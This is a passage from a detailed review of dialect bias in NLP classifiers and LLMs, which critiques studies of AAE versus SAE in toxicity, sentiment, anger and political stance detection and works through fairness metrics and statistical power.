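Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, examined which features of AAE lead a classifier to label text as toxic. They trained BERT models on the two datasets that Sap and colleagues had used and applied them to 50,000 tweets with an AAE score of at least 0.9. They then replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets with milder words. The model trained on the smaller dataset classified 96.2% of these tweets as offensive before the change and 64.1% after it. With the model trained on the larger dataset, the share classified as abusive fell from 67.8% to 51.0%, and the share classified as hateful fell from 27.9% to 5.5%.

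In a manual check of 50 tweets, the substitutions removed every swear word and preserved the meaning in 78%. Some of the remaining flags were correct. For example, "Brittany dry ass" became "Brittany dry butt", which is still an insult. Bose, Pandey and Fund later repeated the experiment and also found that milder wording reduced the flags, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on which replacement words they chose.

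To examine grammar, Harris and colleagues searched the tweets for phrases typical of AAE, such as "he be", "she done" and "ain't nobody". Tweets with these features got much the same labels as the rest. For instance, the model trained on the smaller dataset labeled 27.9% of tweets with phrases such as "he be" as offensive, compared with 28.5% of all 50,000. Harris and colleagues conclude that the grammar they examined has little influence.

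The comparison cannot support that conclusion about AAE versus SAE, because every tweet in it had a high AAE score. A classifier that penalised all AAE equally would produce the same flat pattern. The phrase list also includes "gonna", "wanna" and "y'all", which are widely used outside AAE. The study is good evidence that swear words matter a great deal, but testing the effect of grammar requires SAE versions of the same sentences, which Harris and colleagues recommend for future work.

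### Sentiment and emotion in LLMs

In 2025, Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari, in *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether LLMs judge the tone of a tweet differently when it is in SAE. They took 5,000 AAE tweets of more than ten words and had GPT-4o-mini translate them into SAE. Claude 3 Haiku, Phi-3-medium, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini itself then labelled both versions positive, neutral or negative. The measure was the share of tweets that kept their label:

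DGI = (number of tweets with the same label in AAE and SAE) / (number of tweets)

Dialectic Group Invariance (DGI) is the share of labels that stay the same when a text is translated from one dialect to the other. A model that ignored dialect would score 1 if the translations were perfect. Llama and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79, Phi-3 0.78 and Claude 0.72, so 21% to 28% of labels changed, depending on the model.

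Hassan and colleagues conclude that all the models are biased against AAE, Llama most and Claude least, but their numbers only partly support this. Claude changed its label more often than any other model, which is hard to reconcile with calling it the least biased. The evidence against Llama is that it labeled 3,101 of the AAE tweets negative, far more than Claude (2,222) or Phi-3 (2,099). But Llama also labeled at least 2,594 of the SAE versions negative, so much of the difference between models reflects a general tendency to label tweets negative in either dialect.

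The direction of the changes is better evidence, but an error in the paper's figures makes it uncertain. Claude called 198 tweets negative in AAE but positive in SAE, and only 35 positive in AAE but negative in SAE. This would be a clear tilt against AAE if the figures were right. However, the paper reports 2,054 positive AAE tweets for Claude, while the three figures it adds to get that total (35, 380 and 1,439) sum to 1,854. At least one of these four numbers is wrong, and if it is the 35, the tilt could disappear.

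The translations also changed more than dialect. In a tweet advising people not to be "such a bitch" about things, GPT-4o-mini softened the phrase to "so difficult", and the milder wording may deserve a milder label. Other tweets have no obvious correct label, and the dataset had no human labels for comparison. Claude gave different labels to the two versions of a tweet that thanks God for the morning and then asks for strength "cuz these ppl irking my nerves". The writer sounds both grateful and annoyed, so either label is defensible, but a consistent model would give both versions the same one. The 2026 audit in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which used a larger set of translated tweets, found that labels changed in 15% to 53% of pairs across six models.

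*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compares different real tweets instead of translating them. The researchers collected 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area and had people annotate the emotions in 875 of them. For tweets with many AAE features, they used only the judgements of African American annotators fluent in AAE. Judged against these labels, GPT and BERT-based models wrongly detected anger in AAE tweets more than twice as often as in tweets with few AAE features. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, had a false positive rate for anger of 60% on AAE tweets and 25% on the others. Across the full collection, predicted anger was also higher in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents, although the correlation was modest (0.27).

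This is stronger evidence of error than the sentiment results, because people who know the dialect judged whether the anger was there. One weakness of the design is that only the AAE-heavy tweets were restricted to these annotators. If they are generally less likely to see anger than other annotators, part of the gap comes from who did the labelling. The two groups of tweets may also differ in topic.

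The LLMs in these tests are small or several generations old, and models released in late 2026 may do better. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that larger models changed their hate-speech labels less often when the text contained cues to the speaker's identity, although dialect cues still changed more labels than explicit statements of identity did. But a larger model isn't always more consistent, since the largest of the six in the 2026 sentiment audit, Llama 3.1 70B, changed its label on 53% of pairs.

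### What carries over to stance

Annotators' dislike of AAE leads to model errors less directly in stance detection than in toxicity detection. An annotator who dislikes AAE can easily label it "toxic" because the label is a criticism, but that dislike gives no reason to choose "in favour of Trump" over "against Trump". A zero-shot LLM also has no labelled stance examples from which to learn annotators' habits.

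Disparities can arise even when neither label is good or bad. In a study of influenza tracking on social media, researchers trained three types of classifier to recognise tweets about flu. The false positive rates for AAE and SAE differed by 0.01 to 0.35, and the false negative rates by 0.01 to 0.23. AAE tweets made up only 2% to 5% of the examples in each class, so the models had little AAE to learn from, and chance may account for some of the larger gaps.

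The most likely link to stance is tone. A model that detects anger where there is none, and treats anger as opposition, will misclassify supportive tweets written in AAE. Suppose a model has SpanEmo's error rates and labels 60% of calm AAE tweets and 25% of calm SAE tweets as angry, and that this leads it to answer "against" for one in five of the supportive tweets affected. It would then misclassify 12% of calm, supportive AAE tweets for this reason, compared with 5% of the SAE ones. On tweets that oppose the target, the same error would push the model towards the correct answer, and more often in AAE. Recall would therefore be lower in AAE than in SAE for "favour" and higher for "against", and overall accuracy could be the same in both dialects.

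## How a disparity in stance labels is computed

Overall accuracy can hide a bias towards one label, so researchers borrow measures from algorithmic fairness that were developed for decisions such as lending and bail. Dubreuil and colleagues use three. Each subtracts a rate for SAE texts from the same rate for AAE texts, so the result lies between −1 and 1, and zero means no gap.

### Three measures

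Let y be a text's true stance, as judged by human annotators, and ŷ the label that the model gives it. P(a | b) is the share of the texts meeting condition b that also meet condition a. For the label "against", the three measures are:

Equal opportunity gap = P(ŷ = against | y = against, AAE) − P(ŷ = against | y = against, SAE)

Demographic parity gap = P(ŷ = against | AAE) − P(ŷ = against | SAE)

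Predictive parity gap = P(y = against | ŷ = against, AAE) − P(y = against | ŷ = against, SAE)

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the two dialects in recall, the share of texts opposing the target that the model labels "against". The demographic parity gap is the difference in the share of all texts that the model labels "against", whatever their true stance. The predictive parity gap is the difference in precision, the share of texts labelled "against" that do oppose the target.

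Dubreuil and colleagues call the demographic parity gap "disparate impact", which can be confusing because other researchers use that name for a ratio. A common rule of thumb for the ratio is that one group's rate of favourable decisions should be more than 80% of the other's.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined equal opportunity for decisions with one "advantaged" outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it whatever group they belong to. Stance has no advantaged outcome, since it is no better to be labelled a supporter of Trump than an opponent, so researchers have to compute the gap once for "against" and once for "favour". If a model labelled every AAE text "against", its recall for AAE opponents would be perfect, and the "against" gap alone would suggest that it classifies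 AAE very well. The "favour" gap would show that it mislabels every AAE supporter.

### A worked example

Suppose the target is Trump, and a researcher has 100 texts for each combination of stance and dialect. The model must choose a side, with these results:

| Dialect and true stance | Model answers "against" | Model answers "favour" |
|---|---|---|
| AAE, against | 88 | 12 |
| AAE, favour | 30 | 70 |
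| SAE, against | 80 | 20 |
| SAE, favour | 22 | 78 |

The equal opportunity gap for "against" is 0.88 − 0.80 = +0.08, and for "favour" it is 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08. The model labels 118 of the 200 AAE texts and 102 of the 200 SAE texts "against", so the demographic parity gap for "against" is 0.59 − 0.51 = +0.08. Those labels are correct for 88 of the 118 AAE texts and 80 of the 102 SAE texts, so the predictive parity gap is 0.746 − 0.784, or about −0.04.

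The gaps differ in sign, but both arise because the model answers "against" more often when a text is in AAE. It therefore identifies more of the real opponents but also mislabels more supporters as opponents. Overall accuracy does not reveal this, because the model labels 158 of 200 texts correctly in each dialect.

With two labels and equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the equal opportunity gaps determine both the demographic parity gap and the gap in accuracy:

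Demographic parity gap for "against" = ½ × (gap for "against" − gap for "favour")

Accuracy gap = ½ × (gap for "against" + gap for "favour")

In this example, the demographic parity gap is 0.08 and the accuracy gap is 0. If both equal opportunity gaps had been −0.08, the demographic parity gap would have been 0 and the accuracy gap −0.08. The model would then classify AAE texts less accurately without favouring either label. Equal opportunity gaps with opposite signs therefore indicate that the model leans towards one label, while gaps with the same sign indicate that it classifies one dialect more accurately than the other.

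### When the two groups hold different views

In real collections of tweets, one stance is often more common in one dialect than in the other. Suppose the AAE sample has 180 texts against Trump and 20 in favour, while the SAE sample still has 100 of each. The model and its recall for each combination of stance and dialect are unchanged.

| Measure (AAE minus SAE) | AAE sample 100 against, 100 in favour | AAE sample 180 against, 20 in favour |
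|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity gap, "against" | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Equal opportunity gap, "favour" | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Demographic parity gap, "against" | +0.08 | +0.31 |
| Predictive parity gap, "against" | −0.04 | +0.18 |
| Accuracy gap | 0 | +0.07 |

The equal opportunity gaps stay the same because each is computed within a single true stance. The demographic parity gap nearly quadruples, mostly because more of the AAE texts are against Trump. If the model had the same recalls on AAE as on SAE, the gap would still be 0.23. The remaining 0.08 comes from the difference in recalls. The predictive parity gap changes sign because 90% of the AAE texts are against Trump, so an "against" label on them is usually right, however readily the model gives it.

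A perfect classifier would do worse on demographic parity here, because it would label 90% of the AAE texts and 50% of the SAE texts "against", a gap of 0.40. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity for this reason and because a bad classifier can satisfy it. In the balanced samples, for instance, a model that labelled every AAE text correctly and every SAE text by coin flip would label about half the texts in each dialect "against", so its demographic parity gap would be close to zero.

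Studies avoid these distortions by balancing the samples so that supporters and opponents are equally common within each dialect. Dubreuil and colleagues did this by discarding texts at random. Balancing makes the demographic and predictive parity gaps interpretable, but the equal opportunity gap is interpretable without it, and discarding texts makes estimates of recall less certain. Cutting the 180 AAE opponents to 20 would widen the 95% margin of error on their recall from about ±0.05 to ±0.14. Precision in a balanced sample is also a poor guide to precision in everyday use. In the example, 75% of the "against" labels on AAE texts are correct in the balanced sample, compared with 96% in the unbalanced one.

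Even when the AAE and SAE tweets are balanced by stance, they can differ in other ways. For example, opponents of Trump who write in AAE might be blunter than those who write in SAE, which would make their stance easier to recognise in any dialect. Hardt and colleagues call measures of this kind "oblivious" because they use only the group, the true answer and the prediction, and prove that such measures cannot always distinguish situations with different causes. An equal opportunity gap therefore shows that a model's recall differs between two sets of texts, but does not show that dialect is the reason.

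Demographic parity is more useful when the same messages appear in both dialects, because the true stances are then equally common by design. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses such a measure on paired texts. Its "dialect gap" is the share of AAE texts for which a model answers yes to a question, minus the corresponding share of SAE texts.

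### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

When the outcome being predicted is more common in one group and the model makes mistakes, removing one gap usually creates another. This problem was behind a public controversy over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, predictive parity forces some difference in the error rates. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

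Her argument rests on an equation that follows from the definitions. Applied to stance, with p as the share of texts that are against Trump, it is:

share of supporters labelled "against" = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Precision and recall here are those for "against". In the SAE sample, p is 0.5, precision is 0.784 and recall is 0.80, so the model mislabels 22% of supporters. If 60% of the AAE texts are against Trump and the model has the same precision and recall for them, p / (1 − p) rises from 1 to 1.5, and the model must mislabel 33% of AAE supporters. The equal opportunity gap for "favour" is then −0.11, even though precision and recall are the same for both dialects. If 90% of the AAE texts were against Trump, the model would have to mislabel 198% of supporters, which is impossible, so precision and recall could not both match those in the SAE sample.

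Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that output probabilities. Their versions of these conditions can hold at the same time only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly. In stance detection, perfect prediction would also close the equal opportunity and predictive parity gaps, but the demographic parity gap would equal the real difference in opinion between the groups.

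When a study reports several measures, at least one will therefore often be nonzero. The two equal opportunity gaps measure dialect bias most directly because they compare only texts with the same stance.

### Chance and absolute averages

Chance can produce even those gaps. In the worked example, the +0.08 for "against" has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10, so a model with no dialect bias could easily produce it. Ethayarajh (2020) calculated in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* that establishing a five-point accuracy gap with 95% confidence takes about 11,900 examples. That figure is based on the largest possible variance and a cautious bound. The usual approximation gives roughly 1,000 to 1,500 examples, still far more than many bias tests have.

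The direction of a gap is also unstable in small samples. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations and compared recall for men and women. The gap for surgeons was usually negative, but it was sometimes positive with the smaller training samples. With the smallest training sample, the test set had only 41 predicted surgeons. Demographic parity was steadier, and the study recommends it for small datasets. That advice makes sense in stance detection only if the samples are balanced.

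Researchers who test several targets often want a single number per model. Dubreuil and colleagues get one by averaging the absolute values of the equal opportunity gaps. In the worked example, the gaps of +0.08 and −0.08 give an average of 0.08. A model that leans towards "favour" in AAE by the same amount also scores 0.08, as does one that classifies AAE more accurately by that amount for both stances. The average therefore doesn't show whether a model makes AAE authors look more hostile to Trump or more supportive.

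The average absolute gap is positive even for a model with no bias. Suppose a model's true recall is 0.80 in both dialects, and each gap is based on 100 texts per dialect. Chance will make some gaps positive and others negative, with an average absolute size of about 0.045, or about 0.064 with 50 texts per dialect. Adding more targets does not bring this average towards zero, because absolute gaps cannot cancel out.

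Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that several common summaries of group differences are too high on average for this reason, most of all when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, does not fix this because each resample adds its own noise. The resulting interval can be centered near an inflated value and miss the true one. On a standard income dataset, the usual methods showed statistically significant disparities that disappeared once Lum and colleagues corrected for the noise.

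A simple check is to shuffle the dialect labels among texts with the same target and true stance, then recompute the absolute average. Repeating this thousands of times shows which averages chance alone would produce. The real average is evidence of a disparity only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

### Neutral answers to a two-sided question

The formulas work most simply when every answer is "favour" or "against". LLMs sometimes answer "neutral" even when the prompt tells them to choose, and the way researchers count these answers can reverse a result. Suppose there are 100 texts against Trump in each dialect, and the model responds as follows:

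| Dialect | "Against" | "Favour" | "Neutral" | Recall, neutral counted as a miss | Recall, neutral left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 60 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| SAE | 75 | 15 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The equal opportunity gap is −0.15 if neutral answers count as misses and +0.09 if the researcher leaves them out. Both calculations are correct. The first is based on how often the model identifies an opponent as one, which matters for an opinion total, and the second is based on how often the model is right when it takes a side.

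Researchers follow both conventions. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, count a failed answer as a miss for the text's true stance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests judgements of blame and responsibility, excludes invalid answers but reports their number. They made up only 1.5% of the total, so the choice could hardly affect the results. The choice matters much more for Dubreuil and colleagues, because one of their five models failed to choose a side on 61% of the political tweets. Their equal opportunity formula, read literally, counts those answers as misses, but their F1 scores leave them out, and the paper does not state which rule the fairness results follow.

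Leaving out unanswered texts can also widen a gap. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers abstain when their confidence was low. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the items raised a classifier's accuracy from 65% to 75% on the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% on the next-lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. An LLM may answer "neutral" for reasons other than low confidence, so the effect may differ in stance detection.

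The safest approach is to compute the gaps both ways and report the rate of neutral answers for each dialect. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating the fairness of generative models, similarly recommends keeping refusals in the results and treating a difference in refusal rates between groups as itself a disparity.

This kind of disparity may be the more likely one in newer models. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on 2,584 Chinese conversations with "neutral" as a permitted label, it confused "favour" with "against" only 35 times but made 620 errors involving "neutral". If the same holds for English tweets, a model that has trouble with AAE would more often miss an author's stance than mistake it for the opposite one.

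## The experiment on tweets about Trump, Biden and Sanders

Dubreuil and colleagues presented their experiment at a conference in November 2025. Earlier research on social bias in stance detection had looked at gender and used generated sentences. Dubreuil and colleagues took real tweets that already had stance labels, added a dialect label to each, and compared how well five LLMs recovered the stance in AAE and in SAE.

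### The tweets and their stance labels

Li, Sosea and colleagues (2021) built the *P-Stance* dataset during the 2020 US presidential election. They collected about 2.8 million tweets by searching for supportive (#BidenForPresident), hostile (#SleepyJoe) and neutral (#JoeBiden) hashtags about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. They then removed duplicates, retweets, non-English tweets, and tweets with fewer than 10 or more than 128 words. That left about 2 million tweets, from which they drew 10,000 per politician for labelling.

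Three crowd workers labelled each tweet's stance, and the majority decided. The workers had to live in the United States and have a good record on the platform. Every batch of 1,000 tweets contained 100 that the researchers had already labelled. If a worker got more than a quarter of these wrong, the researchers threw out all of that worker's labels and had the tweets labelled again, which happened to over 20% of the data. In *Applying the Ego Network Model to Cross-Target Stance Detection*, Tacchi, Jamadi Khiabani and colleagues (2024) mistakenly write that the hashtags also determined each tweet's stance. If they had, the dataset would contain guesses instead of human judgements.

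The workers could answer "favor", "against", "none" or "I don't know". They often disagreed about "none". Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.60 with "none" included and 0.81 for "favor" and "against" alone. Li and colleagues dropped the tweets labelled "none" or "I don't know", which left 21,574.

Dubreuil and colleagues also tried to remove hashtags that reveal a tweet's stance. They deleted these hashtags from the ends of tweets and replaced them with neutral ones inside sentences, so that #NeverBernie became #Bernie. Some remained, though. The SAE tweet they print as an example still ends with #ImABidenSupporter, so a model can label it from the hashtag alone.

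Several of these steps affect AAE in particular. More than 40% of the AA-aligned tweets in TwitterAAE have five words or fewer, and the ten-word minimum excludes all tweets that short. Dropping the "none" and "I don't know" tweets removed many ambiguous ones, where dialect's effect should be largest. Dialect bias is therefore rather hard to detect in P-Stance, and a small gap there does not rule out a larger one in everyday tweets.

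The crowd workers did not have to know AAE either. If they assigned the opposite stance to 10% of the AAE tweets and 5% of the SAE tweets, a model that correctly identifies 80% of opponents in both dialects would appear to identify 74% in AAE and 77% in SAE. The labeling errors alone would create a gap of −0.03.

The 2016 classifier labelled 20,575 of the tweets as SAE and only 339 (1.6% of the dataset) as AAE. The other 660 tweets presumably fell into its Hispanic and "Asian" categories, which the experiment did not use. Dubreuil and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but consider the numbers sufficient.

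### Five models and one prompt

The experiment used five models. One was GPT-3.5, OpenAI's standard model before GPT-4. Anyone can download the other four: Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Google's FLAN-T5-large. "8B" and "7B" mean 8 billion and 7 billion parameters. FLAN-T5-large has fewer than one billion.

Dubreuil and colleagues considered two prompts from earlier research. With one, the model gives the label straight away, and with the other, it reasons step by step first. Preliminary trials gave similar results, so they chose the direct prompt because it was much faster. They report results for this wording only, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gaps would change with different instructions.

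To measure the gaps, they drew 1,000 balanced samples, each with equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets and the same mix of supporters and opponents in both dialects. In every sample, they computed the equal opportunity gap (recall in AAE minus recall in SAE) for each target and stance, then averaged each gap across the samples. This gives six gaps per model. The last column below shows the average absolute value of the six.

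| Model | Released | Weighted F1 | Neither FAVOR nor AGAINST | Average absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (version 0125) | 2024 | 0.787 | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| Falcon 7B | 2023 | 0.477 | 12.7% | 0.07 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 2022 | 0.693 | 0.01% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 0.711 | 61.3% | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B (version 0.2) | 2023 | 0.804 | 21.7% | 0.09 |

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the two stances, weighting each by how common it is. With the two stances about equally common, guessing would score around 0.5, so Falcon could not do the task at all. Any gaps in its results are differences in how it guesses.

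Mistral's F1 score is higher than the 0.805 that Li and colleagues reached with a model trained on P-Stance itself, but the F1 scores here leave out every tweet for which a model failed to pick a side. The comparison is also rough because Li and colleagues averaged their F1 over the three politicians. If the omitted tweets count as failures, Mistral identifies the stance of roughly 63% of the tweets, Llama 28% and GPT-3.5 79%. Only GPT-3.5 and FLAN almost always followed the instruction. GPT-3.5 was the more accurate of the two and had the smallest dialect gap of all five models.

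### The abstract and the results

Dubreuil and colleagues write in their abstract that LLMs "exhibit significant stereotypes" in stance detection. One of their two examples is that the models incorrectly associate African-American dialect with opposition to Trump. In their conclusion, they describe the biases as consistent across topics and models. They are much more cautious in their results section, where they report, with some surprise, "very little bias based on African American English" and describe the few biases they did observe as low in magnitude.

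Those few all come from one model, FLAN, which was more inclined to label tweets as against Trump when they were in AAE and as against Biden when they were in SAE. In both cases, the model associates AAE with the Democratic side. The results section reports nothing similar for the other four models, and nothing for Sanders. The abstract refers to "LLMs" on this point, but the finding comes only from FLAN, the smallest and oldest model in the experiment.

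The abstract's word "incorrectly" is also a problem. An equal opportunity gap for "against" is a difference in correct answers, since it counts only tweets whose authors oppose Trump. If FLAN's recall for these tweets is higher in AAE, then FLAN is better at recognising opposition to Trump in AAE. The mistake described in the abstract, labelling AAE authors who support Trump as "against", would appear as a negative gap for "favour". The text of the results section does not mention such a gap.

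Dubreuil and colleagues report no significance tests, so "significant" is not a statistical claim here. The five models have six gaps each, or 30 in total. Even if none of the models had any dialect bias, one or two of the 30 gaps would be expected to fall outside the range that covers chance 95% of the time. FLAN's two tendencies are about what chance alone would produce.

### What chance alone would produce

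The size of the noise can be estimated, although only approximately. If the 339 AAE tweets are spread evenly over three targets and two stances, there are about 56 for each combination. For a model with a recall of 0.8, the standard error of the recall on 56 tweets is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 56) = 0.053

The SAE tweets add almost nothing to the uncertainty in the gap. Each of the 1,000 samples contains a different selection of SAE tweets, so the average across samples draws on the whole pool of around 3,400 tweets per combination and has a standard error of 0.007. The standard error of the gap is therefore also about 0.053, and its 95% margin of error is about ±0.10.

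If a gap is only normally distributed noise around zero, its average absolute size is 0.8 times its standard error. Here that is 0.04, the same as GPT-3.5's score.

The 1,000 samples do not help with this, because every sample seems to contain the same 339 AAE tweets. The dataset has only 339, and the paper lists that number both before and after balancing. If so, only the SAE tweets change between samples, and anything unusual about the AAE tweets is present in every sample. The paper's error bars, which show how much the gap varied from sample to sample, therefore mainly reflect the choice of SAE tweets. They do not show how different the result might have been with another 339 AAE tweets.

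The table repeats the estimate for each model, using the model's F1 score as a stand-in for its recall. The last column gives the level that the average of six gaps would exceed one time in twenty if the model had no dialect bias. A range means the result depends on whether tweets without a usable label count as misses or are excluded.

| Model | Reported average gap | Expected from chance | Exceeded by chance 1 time in 20 |
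|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.08–0.09 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.07–0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07–0.08 |

GPT-3.5 and Falcon show no sign of a dialect gap. Llama's result is either slightly unusual or ordinary, depending on what happened to the 61% of tweets for which it did not choose a side. FLAN's result is borderline. Mistral's is slightly past the borderline, which makes it the best candidate for a real disparity, but the results section singles out a different model. An average of absolute values also doesn't show which dialect Mistral favors.

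I would not be right to read much into one model out of five crossing a one-in-twenty line.

All five models labelled the same 339 AAE tweets, so if those tweets were unusually easy or hard, several models' results would shift together. The table's estimates of the chance level are also on the low side. An uneven spread of AAE tweets over the targets would raise the chance level, because noise would increase more in the smaller groups than it would fall in the larger ones. Taking absolute values within each sample before averaging would also raise it, to about 0.06 for a recall of 0.8.

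In any of these models, a gap of 0.3 on the tweets labelled AAE would be more than five standard errors from zero, so the experiment would have detected it. But wrong dialect labels could have hidden a moderate bias. If only 42% of the tweets labelled AAE are really in AAE, as in the test on web pages, a true gap of 0.2 would appear as 0.08, which is within the margin of error.

### How many tweets would be enough

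Dubreuil and colleagues write that their samples are small but sufficient to demonstrate bias. That holds only for large biases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error. For a gap of 0.05 and a recall of 0.8, with plenty of SAE tweets for comparison, the number of AAE tweets needed for each target and stance is

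0.8 × 0.2 × (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 500

Covering three targets and two stances would require about 3,000 AAE tweets, nearly nine times as many as the experiment had. Detecting a gap of 0.10 would require a quarter as many, or about 125 per combination of target and stance, which is still more than double the 56 available.

The tweets probably exist already. Li and colleagues offer the roughly 2 million tweets left after their filtering as a companion to P-Stance. If 1.6% of those also get the AAE label, about 31,000 tweets are candidates, including nearly 5,000 about Biden, who has the fewest. Researchers could pick the candidates first and pay for stance labels only on those. About 72% of the tweets that Li and colleagues sent to crowd workers ended up in the dataset, so 3,000 usable tweets would require labelling a little over 4,000. The real number would be higher, since AAE speakers would reject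 some candidates, and AAE tweets supporting Trump may be scarce.

### Text complexity

Dubreuil and colleagues ran a parallel test on how complex a text is, and the gaps there were mostly larger. They used the Flesch reading-ease formula:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Short sentences and short words give a high score. Texts scoring 80 or more counted as low complexity and those below 30 as very high, with two groups in between. The texts were 4,901 posts from a debating website about abortion, gay rights, marijuana and Barack Obama, and a separate set of tweets about Trump and Biden. The gap is the recall for one complexity group minus the recall for the rest.

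| Model | Average absolute gap, complexity | Average absolute gap, dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 0.07 |

By the same kind of estimate as before, chance would account for roughly 0.05 of the complexity averages. The averages for Falcon, Mistral and FLAN are well above that.

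The most striking result was for posts opposing marijuana, where Mistral's recall was about 0.4 lower when the post was simply written. For example, if it recognised 70% of the other opposing posts, it would recognise only 30% of the simply written ones. If low-complexity posts are spread over the topics like the dataset as a whole, only about 19 of them oppose marijuana, and the standard error is around 0.12. The gap is still more than three times the standard error. GPT-3.5 and FLAN showed gaps in the same direction.

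The direction varied on other topics. Mistral, FLAN and GPT-3.5 tended to label complex posts as favourable to Obama, while Falcon did the opposite. GPT-3.5 and Llama were more likely to label complex posts as opposing gay rights. All five models were less likely to label the most complex tweets as against Biden, and there was hardly any gap on abortion. The models don't seem to follow one rule about simple or complex writing. They may associate a style with a view on a particular issue, or the simple and complex posts on that issue may differ in content, since they are different posts by different people.

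Complexity matters for the dialect result because it overlaps with dialect, and the experiment did not separate the two. Dubreuil and colleagues tested dialect only on P-Stance, which had too few complex tweets for their purposes, and complexity only on the other two datasets, which had hardly any AAE.

The formula also depends heavily on punctuation. The paper's example of an AAE tweet has 31 words, about 45 syllables and no full stops, so it counts as a single sentence. It scores about 53, which puts it in the second most complex of the four groups. If full stops divided the same words into five sentences, the tweet would score about 78 and move to an easier group. So when someone leaves out punctuation only because they are typing in a hurry, the formula can rate the tweet as complex and the dialect classifier can label it AAE. A study with enough AAE tweets could compare AAE and SAE tweets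 with similar scores and punctuation to see whether a dialect gap remained.

### Newer models and newer posts

By December 2026, the newest of the five models was more than two and a half years old. Dubreuil and colleagues note that larger versions might do better at the task and reveal other biases. No known study has replicated the experiment on current models.

Researchers have tested newer models on stance without looking at dialect. In October 2026, Li, Ning and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the 3,006 test items of VAST, a collection of English texts on many topics. Choosing among three labels, the models reached F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.75, respectively. These scores are not comparable with those on P-Stance, which has different texts and only two labels. But both models returned a valid label for every item, so the failure to follow instructions that makes Llama's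 result hard to interpret may be less of a problem now. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tests 19 newer models on dialect, including GPT-5, but none of its 16 labels is a stance.

PolitiSky24, a Bluesky dataset on Trump and Kamala Harris, has newer political posts, but its labels are unsuitable for a direct test of dialect bias. Rostami and colleagues labelled users, not single posts, and most of the labels come from an LLM, DeepSeek-V3. Testing another LLM against these labels would measure its agreement with DeepSeek-V3. If both models misclassified AAE in the same way, the test would show no gap between the dialects.

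Those labels are also more accurate for some stances than for others. DeepSeek-V3 matched the labels of three human experts for 91% of the users who opposed a candidate, 76% of those who supported one and 67% of those who did neither. It often mistook neutral reports of good news about a candidate for support. The experts labelled only 446 users, and if AAE were as rare among them as in P-Stance, about seven would write in it. Bluesky's users also lean left and mostly oppose Trump, so there would be almost no AAE authors who support him, the group that a model with FLAN's tendency would be most likely to misread.

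The posts are more useful than the labels. Rostami and colleagues gathered up to 1,000 recent English posts per user, 2.8 million in total. A researcher could therefore judge a user's dialect from thousands of words instead of one tweet, much as Blodgett and colleagues did for their original corpus. AAE speakers could then confirm the dialect of individual posts about Trump and Harris and label each post's stance. This would provide a test for current models that does not depend on another model's answers.

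## Experiments that give models the same message in two dialects

In the test on political tweets, the AAE and SAE posts come from different people with different things to say, and collecting more and newer posts would not change that. Paired texts avoid this problem. Researchers write one message in both dialects, show a model each version separately and compare its answers. The topic, target and true stance are the same in both versions, so the samples need no balancing. Researchers can also detect a changed answer without a human label, although they need one to know which answer is wrong.

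This comparison isolates the effect of dialect only if rewriting the message changes nothing else. If one version is politer, vaguer or better punctuated than the other, the model may be reacting to that difference instead of the dialect.

### Matched-guise probing

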